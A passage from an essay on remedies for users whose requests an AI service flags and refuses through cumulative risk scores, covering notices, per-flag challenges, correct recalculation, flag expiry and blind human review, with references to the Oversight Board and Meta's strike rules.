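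Some bans involve almost no history. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. According to Meta, the account had posted nothing else. The user didn't appeal, but Meta referred the ban to the Board because such accounts are difficult to assess. The Board hasn't decided the case yet. Figures like Anthropic's would count this only as a ban without an appeal.

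### Notice when a flag is added

There seem to be no studies of how well possible remedies would work for AI refusals, so we have to judge them by how they would operate and by experience elsewhere. An obvious first step is to notify users when a service adds a flag, not when it later refuses a request. At that point, the user would still remember the flagged request, and the provider would probably still have the text. The Oversight Board wants platforms to send a notice with every warning or penalty and to give users a downloadable dashboard of their past violations.

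A notice for every small increase in a risk score would quickly become annoying. But if the service sent notices only for high-scoring requests, the user whose requests each score 0.21 would get no warning before the service refused the fourteenth. The service could instead send a notice when the running total reaches 0.8. That user would then get a notice after the seventh request, and the user in the worked example would get one after the second.

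Early notices would also give attackers more chances to probe the system. A provider could limit this by including the dates of the requests that counted but not their scores.

### A right to challenge each event

A right to challenge individual events particularly helps people whose accounts someone else has used. If they can show when the intruder gained access, the reviewer can strike out everything from that period at once. People should also be able to give one explanation for several flags, such as a letter confirming that they work in network security. Otherwise, they may have to repeat the same argument to several reviewers, who could reach different conclusions.

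The service also has to decide whether a disputed flag counts during the review. American credit-card billing law, which Kaminski and Urban use as a case study, lets cardholders withhold a disputed amount while the company investigates. An AI service could similarly suspend a disputed flag. Attackers would then dispute every flag, so the service would need exceptions for serious violations and for people who repeatedly made false claims.

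Individual challenges are a poor way to fix a classifier that repeatedly and wrongly flags members of an entire profession. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law article, proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a nurses' association could challenge how a service scores questions about overdoses, and a successful challenge could remove thousands of flags.

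### Recalculating after a correction

A correction achieves little unless the service updates the total. The second request in the worked example originally added 0.4, but only 0.256 of that is left by the fourth request. Subtracting 0.256 gives the correct total of 1.096. If the service subtracted the original 0.4 instead, the total would be 0.952, and the service would lift the refusal by mistake.

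Even one correction helps a little if the service recalculates properly. The service would still refuse the fourth request, but the next harmless one would bring the total down to 0.88 and get an answer instead of another refusal.

The service may have to correct more than the total. If it permanently flagged the account when the total reached 1, that flag would remain after the user overturned two earlier scores. The service would have to replay the whole sequence to find out that it should never have set the flag.

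A replay can also preserve an unfair restriction. Suppose the user resent the fourth request immediately after the refusal, and the repeat added another 0.6. With the first two flags removed, the total is 0.84 at the fourth request, so the service should have answered it. But the total at the repeat is 1.27, so a mechanical replay would still end in a restriction. A fair recalculation should leave out the repeat, since the user sent it only because of the mistaken refusal.

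### Letting flags expire

Letting strikes expire helps people who never appeal, and it requires no reviewer or evidence. Meta's strikes expire after one year. For most violations, Meta also doesn't add a strike when it acts on a post more than 90 days old. People are then less likely to have to defend something they barely remember.

The main drawback is that a patient attacker can wait for flags to expire. A short expiry period also has little effect on a permanent ban, unless the company reconsiders the ban when the flags behind it expire. Expiry doesn't correct mistakes either. If a classifier wrongly flags a nurse's questions, the old flags will disappear, but new ones will replace them whenever the nurse asks something similar. A company should still review disputes about expired flags when those disputes could reveal a fault that affects other people.

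### Review without the history

An appeal needs a new look at the evidence. The Oversight Board points out that repeating the same automated process isn't an effective appeal. A human reviewer can also be too quick to agree with the original decision, especially after seeing a long list of flags. One way to reduce this bias is to show the reviewer the request first and the history only after they have written down an opinion.

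Applying this method to the fourth request alone would settle very little. The service would have answered that request on a new account, so the reviewer would probably find it acceptable too. The method is more useful for checking the individual flags. Four reviewers could each score one request without seeing the others or the original score. If they gave scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the total would be 0.93, and the service should have answered.

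This would be expensive. Four separate reviews and a final one for each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have meant about two million reviews in six months. It makes more sense to reserve the method for permanent bans and other serious restrictions.

The final review is necessary because separate reviewers could miss a harmful project split into harmless parts, or misjudge a request that an earlier message made acceptable. The last reviewer should therefore read the whole record and, if they still support the refusal, explain which combination of requests justified it. The user could then respond to a specific claim about how the requests fit together instead of arguing over four separate scores.
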